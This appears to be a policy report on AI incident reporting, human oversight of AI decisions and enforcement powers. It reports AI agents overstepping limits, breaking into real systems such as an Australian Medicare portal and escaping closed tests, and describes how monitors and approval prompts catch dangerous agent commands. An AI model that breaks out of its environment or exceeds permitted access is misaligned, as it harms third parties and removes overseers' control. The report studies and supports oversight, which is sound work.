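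The causes of AI incidents are in some ways harder to establish than those of air accidents. Air accident investigators have the wreckage and flight recorders, whereas METR found gaps and falsified entries in OpenAI's records. But AI investigators can run the same model in the same test a thousand times to see how often it fails, which air accident investigators can't do with a crashed aircraft. For this to work, a law would have to make developers keep old models and test environments.

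The most serious difference is the lack of an agreed measure of exposure. Suppose two developers each report 20 break-ins in one million agent runs, but the first developer's runs last a minute on average and the second's last an hour. Their rates per run are identical, but the first developer's agents break in 60 times as often per hour. Neither measure is obviously right, since an agent with administrator passwords can do more damage in a minute than a chatbot can in a day. Regulators could collect data on runs, hours and levels of access separately until they learn which best predicts harm.

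Measuring how often unsafe events occur has been difficult even in aviation. NASA once surveyed thousands of pilots by telephone to do this, but a National Academies committee recommended against using the public data to estimate rates or trends because of problems in the survey's design.

The lesson that transfers best to AI is that mandatory reporting should be paired with legal protection. That protection should apply to the report and be withdrawn for serious misconduct. There is also a strong case for sending reports to a body other than the enforcement agency. However, there is little evidence that either mandates or legal protection would reduce AI accidents.

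### A comparison that could settle the dispute

Comparing American states will not help much. California, New York and Illinois will regulate mostly the same companies, and a developer that improves its monitoring because of one state's law will improve it everywhere.

Comparing reports of the same incident would be more informative. When a developer has to report one incident to several governments, each could record which facts it received. If the developer consistently disclosed more to governments that limit the use of reports in court, the legal protection would probably be the reason. This would take little work, but the governments would need to share the reports, and some incidents would be reported to only one of them.

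A trial could show more clearly whether mandates and legal protection produce useful reports. Eight developers could take part for a year, under a law that let the regulator vary the rules for near misses but kept the duty to report grave events unchanged. Each developer would spend three months under each of four arrangements: compulsory reporting with legal protection, compulsory reporting without it, voluntary reporting with it, and voluntary reporting without it. The order would differ between developers, so that a general improvement in AI safety during the year would not favour whichever arrangement came last.

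Independent auditors would stage realistic near misses inside each developer's tests and record ten important facts about each one, including what staff knew and when. They could then measure the share of these events that the developer reported and how many of the facts it included. If mandatory reporting without legal protection produced as many reports as reporting with protection, and as many facts, the Forum's warning about guarded companies would look wrong. If it produced more reports but half as many facts, legislators would have good reason to add protection. If voluntary reporting with protection did as well as any mandatory arrangement, GovAI would have a weaker case for extending the mandate to near misses.

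The auditors could measure knowledge by counting how often a report led another developer to find and fix the same flaw. A change in accidents would be harder to measure. If the eight developers had 20 break-ins a year and better reporting cut that to 10, the drop could still be luck, because the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 5.5 (√(20 + 10)) from chance alone. A drop from 200 escapes from closed tests to 100 would be convincing, because the standard deviation would be only about 17. The trial should therefore count escapes as well as break-ins. Auditors should take both counts from the logs, because a count based on reports would rise whenever developers reported more honestly.

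Developers would also learn from one another's reports, so an arrangement that worked well would make every participant safer, including those under a different arrangement. A one-year trial could therefore show which rules produce frank reports, but regulators would need several years of log audits to learn whether those reports reduce accidents.

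## Whether human overseers catch AI errors

Under oversight rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people who check an AI system's output are expected to correct some of its mistakes. They will also change some outputs that were right. Researchers have measured how well people check AI output in radiology, recruitment, lending and programming, and most of the results are discouraging.

### When review reduces errors

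Suppose again that a system's error rate is *e*, and that its reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *w* of the right outputs. After review:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first term represents the errors the reviewer missed, and the second represents those the reviewer added. The total is lower than *e* only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. The benefits agency stopped meeting this condition when it bought a better model.

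Suppose the pharmacy software prints 10,000 labels and gets 200 wrong. (These figures are invented.) A pharmacist corrects 70% of the wrong labels, or 140, and mistakenly changes 0.5% of the right ones, or 49. Customers receive 109 wrong labels instead of 200, so the review helps.

The maker then improves the software until only 50 labels in 10,000 are wrong. The same pharmacist corrects 35 of them but introduces errors into about 50 correct labels. Customers now receive about 65 wrong labels, about 15 more than if nobody had checked. This pharmacist's checking breaks even when the software's error rate is *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*), or about 0.7%.

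Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If *H* is the average harm from an error the pharmacist corrects and *h* the average harm from one she adds, the review is worthwhile when

*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *w* × *h*

With the improved software, she corrects 35 errors and adds 50, so her review still reduces harm overall if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than about 1.4 times as harmful as those she adds. That is likely if she catches overdoses and her own mistakes only delay a prescription. But if she catches spelling mistakes and misses overdoses, weighting the errors by harm makes her review look worse than the raw count does. A regulator therefore needs to know *c* for serious errors as well as for errors overall.

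Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system becomes more accurate and errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

### People and AI systems, separately and together

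*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. People with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

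Combining people with an AI system produced better results than either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse results than the AI system alone when the system was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in case-by-case review.

One team tested people who saw an AI system's answers before making their own decisions, on two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in pictures. The AI alone was 73% accurate at both tasks. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's answers, people scored 69% on the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, which was better than either alone. These figures imply that people changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers about reviews to wrong ones, and corrected at least 63% of its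 wrong answers about birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

Most of those AI systems are now out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI system alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some individual figures may be wrong, but the agreement with the earlier meta-analysis makes the overall pattern credible.

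The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments had divided the work this way. The finding is a correlation, so the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. If the finding holds up, having a reviewer repeat the AI's whole decision is a poor use of the reviewer.

### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

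*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a 2023 experiment on automation bias by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

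The table shows the formula applied to the results. The radiologists would have gotten 30% of their ratings wrong if they had accepted every suggestion in the set of 40.

| Radiologists | Wrong suggestions corrected (*c*) | Right suggestions spoiled (*w*) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

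Only the very experienced radiologists improved on the AI's suggestions, by about one percentage point. Real screening software makes far fewer errors, which would weaken the case for review further if *c* and *w* stayed the same. With an AI error rate of 10%, even the very experienced group would get about 21% of ratings wrong. However, radiologists would probably override a system less often if they knew it was that reliable. The radiologists in the experiment also knew that no patient depended on their answers, so the experiment is better evidence that automation bias exists than of how large it is in hospitals.

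Newer studies have found the bias in other forms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as clear without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

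An AI system can also mislead people by failing to raise an alarm. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

Reviewers do not always act on the mistakes they notice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, tested trainee radiologists with misleading AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where the trainees rated the image correctly, they still chose the wrong next step for the patient, in line with the AI's estimate.

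### A screening programme in which AI helped

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also advised the radiologists.

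According to Sánchez, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group without AI, and did 44% less reading. In an interim analysis, both groups had the same rate of false alarms. The final results, published in 2026, counted cancers that came to light between screening rounds, which include those the radiologists had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, so the radiologists using AI found more cancers without missing more.

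Sánchez suggests that AI helped because it pointed to a particular spot, which a radiologist could check quickly by looking. By contrast, checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

MASAI is also weaker evidence for oversight than it appears. No group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone, so the trial shows that AI improved the radiologists' work but doesn't show that they corrected the AI. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer either.

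### Whether overseers keep their skills

Reviewers who rely on AI every day might lose the skill they need to correct it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

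The drop attracted a lot of attention, but the study compared two periods without a control group. The patients, the season or the workload may also have changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison, planned in advance, in which 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, there was no lasting gain or loss.

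The Norwegian trial is the better designed of the two, so the evidence for a loss of skill now looks weak. A small loss is still possible. Neither study followed doctors who had relied on AI for many years or trained with it from the start.

### Overseers and discrimination

A reviewer may also fail to stop an AI system from discriminating. In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan in each of 12 pairs, with real money at stake (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

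One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on its system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and the generic system shifted their choices against women and Italians. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because the professionals partly overrode it in favour of the applicants they preferred.

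Participants did not follow either system very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. As a result, their choices still reflected the AI's discrimination, even though they followed it too rarely to benefit from its accuracy.

If a reviewer overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate, *c* equals *w* in the formula, and review reduces errors only when the system is wrong more than half the time.

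The result also casts doubt on warnings as a safeguard. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but these professionals knew their system was biased and followed it anyway. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a similar result from chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

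Newer evidence on this question is still scarce. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by the two together.

### When the AI system is better than its reviewer

Review is hardest when the system is better than the reviewer. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through six written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

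AI systems have improved much since then. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%.

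Such results also occur outside simulations. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study, based partly on the records of real emergency patients, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors.

Microsoft's study did not test oversight, because the doctors worked separately from the AI system, MAI-DxO, and did not check its answers. But its results suggest how good a reviewer would have to be. MAI-DxO got 17 of every 100 diagnoses wrong. To reduce the total number of errors, a doctor would have to correct a share of the wrong diagnoses almost five times as large as the share of right ones she rejected. If she rejected 5% of the right diagnoses, she would have to correct more than 24% of the wrong ones. A doctor who solves 36% of all the cases alone would probably solve a smaller share of those MAI-DxO got wrong, since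 they are likely to be the hardest. She would also have to recognise which of its diagnoses were wrong.

A generalist who reviewed the final diagnosis would therefore probably add little accuracy on such cases, and could easily reduce it. This might be different in a real hospital, where a doctor can examine the patient and notice something missing from the record. Doctors could also concentrate on severe errors. A doctor who cannot improve on the diagnosis may still know that the proposed drug would kill the patient if the diagnosis were wrong.

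Microsoft plans a hospital study comparing MAI-DxO's assessments with doctors' independent ones. Counting how often the doctors are right when the AI is wrong would give a rough upper limit on what human review could add. The result would not affect the arguments for giving people a human hearing or for holding a person accountable for the decision.

### Watching a car and approving commands

Outside experiments, overseers often have to stay alert for long periods in which nothing goes wrong. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. It alerted the safety driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to take over.

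People who supervise AI agents also have to stay alert through long stretches of routine. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are safe. But users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they seem to examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones.

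In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

An automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding them at a company that already had the monitor would have stopped about 5% of the remaining dangerous commands.

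Anthropic used the study to justify making the automated monitor the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and might have been more careful if they had been. The researchers planted only dangerous commands, so the experiment did not measure how often the testers or the monitor blocked safe ones. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily. It is strong evidence against making a person approve every step an agent takes, although Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

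### What helps overseers

Reviewers need enough time, but none of these studies varied the time per case, so a legal minimum would be a guess. The evidence is clearer for giving reviewers fewer decisions than for giving them more time on each. Anthropic's testers got worse as requests accumulated, and MASAI's radiologists found more cancers while reading less, because the software directed a second reader to the riskiest images.

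Better evidence supports giving overseers independent information. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI was the third reader. If any of the three raised a concern, the case went to a joint discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. The eye-tracking study also supports this, since its readers missed more of the AI's errors when they could see the AI's prompts. The benefits agency could apply this by having officers assess a claim before they see the fraud score, or telephone the claimant, who may have information the model lacks.

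The effect of authority is harder to assess because none of these experiments compared reviewers who had authority to override the AI with reviewers who did not. The Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of its participants, who saw themselves as representing their employers and did not express willingness to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Legal authority to override may therefore have little effect where an employer discourages reviewers from using it.

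Practice at the task seems to help. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, though they still missed more than half. There is less evidence that teaching people about AI helps. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, in which those given advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given normal advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have reduced the effect without removing it.

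Employers can also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planted errors may keep people alert by making errors less rare, but they could also make reviewers too suspicious. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their standards when more of the images than usual show cancer.

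There is therefore limited evidence that planted errors improve oversight, but they are a good way to measure it. If the benefits agency added 100 wrongly flagged fictitious claims to the 12,000 claims it flags each year, and its officers cleared 60 of them, *c* would probably be between 50% and 70%. The agency could estimate *w* by planting correctly flagged claims from fictitious cheats and counting how many the officers cleared. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, because new errors might be harder to spot.

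In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) argues that nobody should rely on human oversight where tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it. A law could build on this by requiring companies and agencies to measure *c* and *w* for each important use, and to replace case-by-case review with other safeguards wherever the review adds more harm than it removes.

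## Who would enforce the duties, and with what powers

A regulator cannot punish a company for failing to report an incident that the regulator does not know about. OpenAI knew by 12 August 2026 that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but it did not tell Services Australia until September. Human oversight is also hard to verify, because a benefits agency can give an inspector the name of the officer assigned to review its fraud flags whether or not she reads the files.

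### How an unreported incident could come to light

A fine deters silence only if the company thinks somebody might find out. Let *R* be what reporting an incident would cost a company in lawsuits and lost customers. If the company stays silent, there is a chance *d* that the incident comes to light anyway, and then it bears *R* plus a fine, *F*. Looking only at money, it should report if

*d* × (*F* + *R*) > *R*

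If *R* is $5 million (an invented figure), California's maximum fine of $1 million is enough only when the chance of exposure is above 83%. The EU's maximum for a company with €40 billion in turnover would be €1.2 billion, so if *R* were €5 million, a 0.4% chance of exposure would be enough. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and companies also care about looking honest. But with fines as low as California's, the state needs a good way of finding incidents.

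Employees are the most obvious source of information, since some of OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May. California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who finds a problem while repairing a server may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead. SB 53 also protects only disclosures about catastrophic danger or breaches of the Act, so it might not protect an employee who told the state about a smaller break-in.

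Auditors can look for incidents too, but a random sample of logs would miss most of them. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, so an auditor reading 1,000 random runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Auditors would do better to plant violations to test the company's own search, then check what the company did about the real ones it found.

Victims and outside evaluators such as Irregular sometimes know about an incident before the developer does. A law could require evaluators to notify the regulator and the developer at the same time. This duty would also protect evaluators' business, because a developer could hardly blame them for obeying the law.

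Penalties for lateness address a different failure, where a company means to report but wants to finish investigating first. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI has admitted it should have shared preliminary findings with Australia sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Once a company has missed the deadline, a flat fine gives it no further reason to hurry. The daily fines in the FRONTIER Act would give it a reason, but they might also lead a company that is already weeks late to keep quiet. Regulators could solve this by reducing the fine for companies that come forward before anyone exposes them.

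| Remedy | What present laws contain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | California protects some safety staff; the EU extends its general whistleblower law to the AI Act | Engineers outside safety roles get less protection in California |
| Compulsory logs | The EU will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months | The rule does not cover developers' test runs |
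| Outside audits | Illinois will require them annually from 2028; the European Commission can evaluate models | SB 53 requires no audit |
| Reports from victims and evaluators | California and New York provide for public reports of critical safety incidents; the EU takes complaints | None of these laws makes an outside evaluator notify the government |
| Penalties for late notice | Up to $1 million in California, $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois, and 3% of turnover or €15 million in the EU | The American maximums are small for the largest companies |

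The EU opened three reporting channels in August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool for the public, a secure tool for people who work with AI providers, and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. The AI Office promises to keep what it receives confidential.

### A regulator, an investigator or a security agency

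The European Commission receives reports about the most powerful models through its AI Office, and it can also demand documents, evaluate a model and impose fines. This arrangement is quick, and the same specialists can use what they learn from one company's report when they question the next. But companies know that what they report may be used in a case against them. California separates receiving reports from enforcement, but its Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the Attorney General, so the separation probably does little to encourage companies to be frank.

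A separate investigator explains what went wrong and leaves punishment to other bodies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena evidence and publish its findings, but it cannot fine an airline or order a repair. The transport department must respond to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days but may reject them. Australia's Transport Safety Bureau can compel people to answer questions even if the answers incriminate them, but those answers are generally not admissible against them. Under the same rules, an investigator of AI incidents could require OpenAI's on-call staff to explain why they let the test continue on 27 June, and the staff would have less reason to fear answering.

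Australia already has something close to this for computer security. The Cyber Security Act 2024 created a Cyber Incident Review Board, which conducts no-fault reviews of serious incidents and can require companies to produce documents. The Board could presumably review a break-in by an AI agent, but it would not help applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool, because that harm involves no security breach.

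An investigator designed this way is easy to ignore or abolish. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, had no power to subpoena evidence. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign, against American telephone companies. An executive order had created the board, so ending its work required no vote in Congress.

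A security agency, such as CISA or the Australian Signals Directorate, has staff on duty at night, can handle secret information, and can warn other likely victims within hours. It is the best place to send an urgent report about an AI agent that is still inside somebody's network. But intelligence agencies exploit software flaws for spying, so they sometimes have a reason to keep a flaw secret. Defence departments buy AI systems from the companies whose failures they would be judging. The Pentagon's Emil Michael, whom the White House task force put in charge of designing its reporting system, has this conflict. Security agencies also have little experience with discrimination or with chatbots that harm their users.

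Recent events at the US government's AI testing centre show how much any of these designs depends on legal independence. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, assesses the safety of new models. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in *The Information* that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

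A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported, citing two former officials, that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

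Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that closeness to the President could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both effects are possible, but the critics have the stronger case. If a testing centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed its conclusions, however much influence it has. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered.

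The obvious protections for the agency are its own budget line, fixed terms for its leaders and a legal duty to publish. These would not protect it completely. President Trump removed an NTSB member in May 2025 despite the member's fixed term.

The three designs can work together. A security agency could take urgent notices, an independent board could investigate serious cases, and a regulator could punish companies that conceal incidents or ignore the board's findings. The regulator would have to gather its own evidence for a prosecution, which would sometimes mean interviewing the same people twice, but that seems acceptable in return for frank answers. A small country without enough specialists for three bodies should at least keep the investigators' interviews away from the people who decide on fines.

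### What enforcers were doing at the end of 2026

The EU has come closest to using its powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

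*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission may therefore build its case on the duty to assess risks, and a court might never consider whether the companies reported properly. A case on either duty would also involve the dispute over the Act's exemption for research.

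The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider for incomplete or misleading answers. The power to fine for bad answers matters more for detection, because it makes a vague reply risky even when the Commission does not yet know what happened. The AI Office's main limit is staff. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

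California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to report, for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or for breaking its own published safety framework. The last ground may prove the most useful because it does not require anyone to have been hurt. If a developer promised in its framework to halt a test after a containment alarm, but its staff let the test run, the state could sue. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services power to inspect developers. The Attorney General can subpoena documents under other state law, but first needs some reason to open an investigation.

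At the federal level, the Super Intelligence Force answers to President Trump and the White House chief of staff and had no statutory authority when it began. But one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, has legal powers as chair of the FTC. Stan reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over the escaped agents. The FTC can demand documents, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates that order. Including METR is a strange choice if the government wants more outside scrutiny, because other evaluators may now hesitate to investigate a developer's incident.

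The Pentagon's Emil Michael has vowed to use a range of executive tools, including export controls, on companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Export controls can stop a company from supplying its models to foreign customers, which could cost far more than any fine in the state laws. But they were designed to keep technology from adversaries. No published rule specifies how late a report must be to trigger them, so a company cannot tell what would count as cooperation, and officials could treat one developer more harshly than another for the same delay.

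Australia plans to create a regulator that could penalise companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents. Its AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do that work. The law has not yet passed, so companies still decide for themselves whether to notify the government, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament, according to Reuters.

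### Why computer crime law fits agents badly

Breaking into a government website is normally a crime, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare portal breach. The law's focus on intent is a large part of what makes prosecution difficult.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. In the Medicare case, an AI agent accessed the computer, and the law does not recognise an AI agent as a person who can commit a crime. OpenAI's staff had asked it to research medical spending, and nothing public suggests that they wanted a break-in. A company's intent normally comes from its employees, so OpenAI appears to have had none either.

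The American law punishes reckless damage to a computer only if the access was intentional. In the Gemini case, the testers wanted the model to break into a fictional company created for their exercise. They did not intend to enter a real company's systems, so this provision would not cover them even if they were careless.

Australia's computer offences are in the Criminal Code Act 1995. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, finds it remarkable that a law three decades old still governs modern AI models. The basic offence requires that a person meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. However, Australian courts can attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A developer that saw its agents break into websites month after month and changed nothing would be easier to prosecute than one whose agent did so once, unexpectedly.

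None of this protects a criminal who tells an agent to attack a hospital, because that person intends the attack and is only using the agent as a tool.

As a way around the problem, Australia's review asked officials to consider, among other options, an offence for AI developers that do too little to stop "harmful conduct" by their models. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone wanted the harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* says no other country has legislated liability on those terms. The idea has a precedent in bribery law. Since 2024, an Australian company has been liable if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent that.

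In a bribery case, a person has committed a recognisable crime and the court decides whether the company should have stopped it. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, so the new law would have to define "harmful conduct" from scratch. If the definition included any unauthorised access, the Medicare break-in would probably qualify. The two sides would then argue over whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI's staff had seen other agents reach the internet in late May, three weeks before the break-in, and that this agent lacked the safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI could reply that no standard at the time said what a research agent needed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws.

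Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too wealthy for fines to hurt. The EU's 3% maximum fine partly addresses this. Criminal liability makes honest reporting riskier, since an engineer who reports a near miss may be describing a colleague's failure to take reasonable steps. If Australia creates the offence, it should limit the use of incident reports as evidence in those prosecutions. PM&C recommended exploring both the offence and protections for reports, so the government could design them together.

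### How to inspect human oversight

An inspector visiting the benefits agency could find its oversight policy in order. Four other kinds of evidence would show more, and two are already stored on the agency's computers.

Override records show how often officers disagree with the fraud model. If officers overturn 2% of flags, and later appeals show that about 70% of flags are wrong, officers cannot be catching more than about 3% of the wrong ones (2% ÷ 70%). The inspector can then conclude, without an experiment, that the review has almost no effect. A high override rate is less conclusive, because officers might be overturning right and wrong flags alike, so the inspector should also check what happened in a sample of the overturned cases.

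Time per decision can show that a review could not have happened. If the one officer who handles 1,000 flags a month spent 40 hours on them, she averaged 2.4 minutes each. If a claimant's file takes ten minutes to read, she did not read most of the files. A long time per decision doesn't prove that a review happened, since an officer can leave a file open without reading it.

Inspectors can plant errors to test whether officers notice mistakes, and a small number can be enough to disprove a high claimed catch rate. Suppose the agency says its officers catch 80% of wrong flags. The inspector adds 30 fictitious claims with wrong flags, and the officers catch 15. If the true rate were 80%, officers would catch 15 or fewer in less than one in 4,000 such tests. The inspector should choose the cases, because the agency would be tempted to choose obvious ones.

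Stop drills test whether anyone can halt the system. The inspector could arrive unannounced on a Sunday, tell the duty manager that the model is flagging thousands of honest people, and time how long staff take to switch it off. The drill should run on a copy of the system or with a safe fallback, so that nobody misses a rent payment. An agent that takes 1,000 steps an hour would take another 100 for every six minutes of delay. Afterwards the inspector would check whether any of the system's passwords still work and whether it left any programs behind.

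A similar drill would suit an AI developer. The inspector could trigger a realistic containment alarm during a test and watch whether the on-call staff stop it, which OpenAI's staff did not do on 27 June. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on agents (ASD, 2026) mentions live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and ways to interrupt an agent. An inspector can also test each of these by creating a situation that calls for it and checking whether it works.

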